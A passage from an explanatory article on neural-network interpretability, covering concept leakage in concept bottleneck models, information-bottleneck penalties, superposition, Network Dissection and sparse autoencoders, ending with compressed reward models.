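where c is the yes-or-no version of the concepts and ĉ is the graded scores. It is the number of bits about the label that the scores add once the yes-or-no answers are known. In the digit example, the answers leave the full bit of uncertainty about odd or even. By Fano's inequality, a classifier that is wrong 31% of the time leaves at most 0.89 bits, so at least 0.11 bits leaked.

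The leak gets larger if the concept layer is too narrow for the task. In another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, the label was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the network had concept units for only two of them. With yes-or-no values for those two, the best possible classifier ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example 87.5% of the time. The jointly trained network did so 99.9% of the time, because the two units also carried information about the third number. Adding an unnamed unit didn't solve the problem, since it often failed to capture the missing concept.

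Restricting the units to yes or no helps in some cases. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), this reduced accuracy to near chance on artificial data whose concepts were unrelated to the label, which is the correct result. But yes-or-no units can also leak information, because identifying one of 200 equally common species takes only 7.6 bits, and 112 such units can hold up to 112 bits.

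### What the bird concepts contain

In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that this is a serious problem for the bird photographs, the standard test for concept models. Koh and colleagues had given all images of a species the same concept labels, decided by majority vote. If most crows in the data have black wings, every crow is labelled as having them, even in a photograph that shows only its head. These labels match what an annotator reported for the individual photograph only about 82% of the time. A network that gets 97% of them right must therefore be predicting some concepts that aren't visible, probably by recognising the species first.

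Saralajew and colleagues then trained classifiers on the annotators' reports for each photograph. The best one identified 37.5% of the birds, while concept models often exceed 70%. The reports contain mistakes and don't record the degree to which a feature is present, so 37.5% isn't a strict limit on the accuracy possible with concepts that carry only their stated meaning. But the gap is large enough to raise the question of where concept models get their additional information.

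Most of the extra information about species in the concept scores came from parts of the image other than the one each concept describes. When each score could depend on the whole photograph, a probe identified the species from the scores 72% of the time. This fell to 43% when each score could depend only on a small patch. Even with this restriction, the scores for body, wing and tail concepts often relied on the bird's head. In a popular variant that represents each concept by a vector, covering the relevant body part barely changed the concept's score. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) had reported earlier that learned concepts don't correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

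Saralajew and colleagues accept that a network with an incomplete list of concepts may need leaked information to be accurate. But a unit called "curved beak" that also responds to other signs of the species misleads someone reading the layer more than a unit with no name would.

### Adding an information bottleneck penalty

If the trouble is surplus information, penalising it seems the obvious remedy. Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, trained concept models to maximise

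I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) − β I(X;C)

where C is the concept layer and Z is the representation just before it. The last term penalises information about the image. They added the penalty to six kinds of concept model, in two versions. The table gives results on the bird photographs for the version that estimates I(X;C) directly. The leakage score measures unwanted information within individual concepts, so lower is better.

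| Concept model | Species accuracy, without and with the penalty | Leakage score, without and with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Graded scores, trained jointly | 70.8%, 72.6% | 4.69, 2.00 |
| Yes-or-no concepts, trained independently | 64.4%, 69.1% | 3.77, 3.69 |
| Probabilistic concepts | 71.8%, 73.4% | 4.30, 2.57 |
| Concept vectors, trained for corrections | 75.9%, 77.3% | 8.74, 6.07 |

For comparison, a network without concepts reached 91.9%. On a set of animal photographs, the penalty made little difference to accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

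The leakage scores improved in most tests, but it's doubtful that compression was the reason. Galliamov and colleagues estimated that the plain concept models leaked more than the penalised ones even though they kept less information about the image. They suggest that the plain models compress indiscriminately and lose useful information along with the rest. If compression were responsible, a stronger penalty should have had a stronger effect, but they tried six values of β and saw no clear pattern. The model with yes-or-no concepts also gained the most accuracy in the table with almost no change in leakage.

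In these models, the total information in the narrow layer was a poor predictor of how well its units matched their names.

### More features than neurons

Most networks have no concept labels, so a researcher has to find out what the units of a narrow layer respond to. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that a network can keep more properties of the input ("features") than it has neurons, which they call superposition. A layer with fewer units than there are useful properties therefore doesn't necessarily keep only the most important ones and drop the rest.

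Their model compresses a list of features x into a smaller number of hidden values h and then tries to recover the list:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training minimises the squared error of each feature, weighted by its importance. Each column of W is the hidden-layer direction that represents one feature. To read a feature, the model measures how far h points in that feature's direction, adds an offset from b and applies the ReLU.

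With five features and two hidden values, what the model stores depends on sparsity, meaning how often the features are zero. If all five are usually active, the model stores the two most important ones, each in its own direction, and ignores the other three. If they are rarely active, it stores all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon.

The pentagon works because of the ReLU. Suppose the directions have length 1 and each feature is either off (0) or on (1). Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so if only feature 1 is on, its reading is 1, its two neighbours' readings are cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and the other two readings are cos 144° ≈ −0.81. An offset of −0.31 brings the neighbours' readings to 0, and the ReLU sets the negative readings to 0.

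| Features that are on | Readings for features 1 to 5 | After the offset and ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, −0.5, −1.62, −0.5 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.5, −0.5 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

In the first two rows, the model identifies the right features, although one reading is too low. In the third, it misses both features that are on and gives a reading for feature 2, which is off. Whether superposition helps depends on how often features are on together. If each feature is on 5% of the time, two or more are on together in only 2.3% of cases. If each is on half of the time, this happens in 81% of cases, and storing two features properly is better.

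Neither hidden unit can be interpreted on its own. If feature 1 points along the first unit's axis, that unit responds to all five features, positively to three and negatively to two. The second unit responds to every feature except feature 1. The layer could not be narrower and still let the output recover each feature when it occurs alone.

Elhage and colleagues used artificial data and warned that it's unclear how far their results apply to real networks. But superposition occurs when there are more features than neurons, so narrowing a layer is more likely to cause it than to prevent it.

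In *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, Marshall and Kirchner (2024) calculate that the best possible code for data like this needs roughly 1 − S neurons per feature, where S is the share of the time that a feature is off. If features are on 10% of the time, one neuron could in principle represent ten of them. They also show that, for some tasks, the best code can almost never be decoded by any reasonably fast method. They therefore expect networks that come close to this code to be very hard to interpret.

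Trained networks usually stay well short of that limit. Storing information redundantly helps them tolerate noise, and when Marshall and Kirchner randomly switched off more of the units during training, the networks' activity became more redundant. A narrow layer has less room for redundancy.

### More recognisable units in a wider layer

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, tested the effect of width on an image network. Their method compares every unit with a large set of visual concepts, from colours and textures to objects, using images in which people have marked where each concept appears. For each unit, they select the places where its activity is in the top 0.5%. The match with a concept is

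(area selected by both the unit and the concept) / (area selected by either)

added up over all the images. If a unit selects 100 pixels, the people marked 200 pixels as "lamp", and 60 pixels are in both, the match is 60/240 = 0.25. They count a unit as a detector of its best concept if the match exceeds 0.04, which is a lenient threshold. In a check on the last convolution of AlexNet, people agreed with 71% of the method's descriptions of units, compared with 91% for descriptions written by other people.

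They then tripled the width of that layer from 256 channels to 768 and trained the network to recognise 365 kinds of places. The wider layer had many more detectors than the standard one, and they covered more concepts, while the network's accuracy was only 0.5 percentage points lower. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 channels, didn't significantly increase the number of concepts.

Bau and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. Besides widening the layer, they removed AlexNet's fully connected layers, so that the widened layer fed the class scores directly after averaging. That change alone may have encouraged recognisable channels. They also counted detectors rather than the share of channels that were detectors, so the average channel may not have become easier to read. Still, the wider layer had more recognisable channels, which is the opposite of what one would expect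 from the narrow-layer claim.

Another of their tests separates what a layer contains from how easy it is to read. They rotated the 256 channels of the standard layer, replacing each one with a random mixture of all of them. A rotation loses no information, so the next layer could undo it and produce exactly the same answers. Yet the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The rotated layer has the same width, information and dimension as the original, so a researcher can't use these measures to determine how readable its units will be.

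### Expanding a layer in order to read it

When features share neurons, a common way to separate them is to train a sparse autoencoder. *SAFER* (2025) explains that a sparse autoencoder describes a layer's d values as a combination of a few directions from a much larger set. It is a way to read a narrow layer by translating it into a much wider one in which few units are active at a time. *SAFER* studies reward models, which are networks that score a language model's answers so that developers can use the scores to train it.

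Reward models have also become a test case for compression, because they tend to reward irrelevant properties of an answer. Miao, Zhang and colleagues added an information bottleneck to a reward model to filter out such properties. In *Compression at a Cost*, Liu and Shukla then trained sparse autoencoders on the representations just before and after the bottleneck in reward models trained on safety preferences. All the features they classed as spurious disappeared after the bottleneck, but the features relevant to safety also weakened. On RewardBench, a broad test of reward models, the standard models had a higher average score than the best compressed one.
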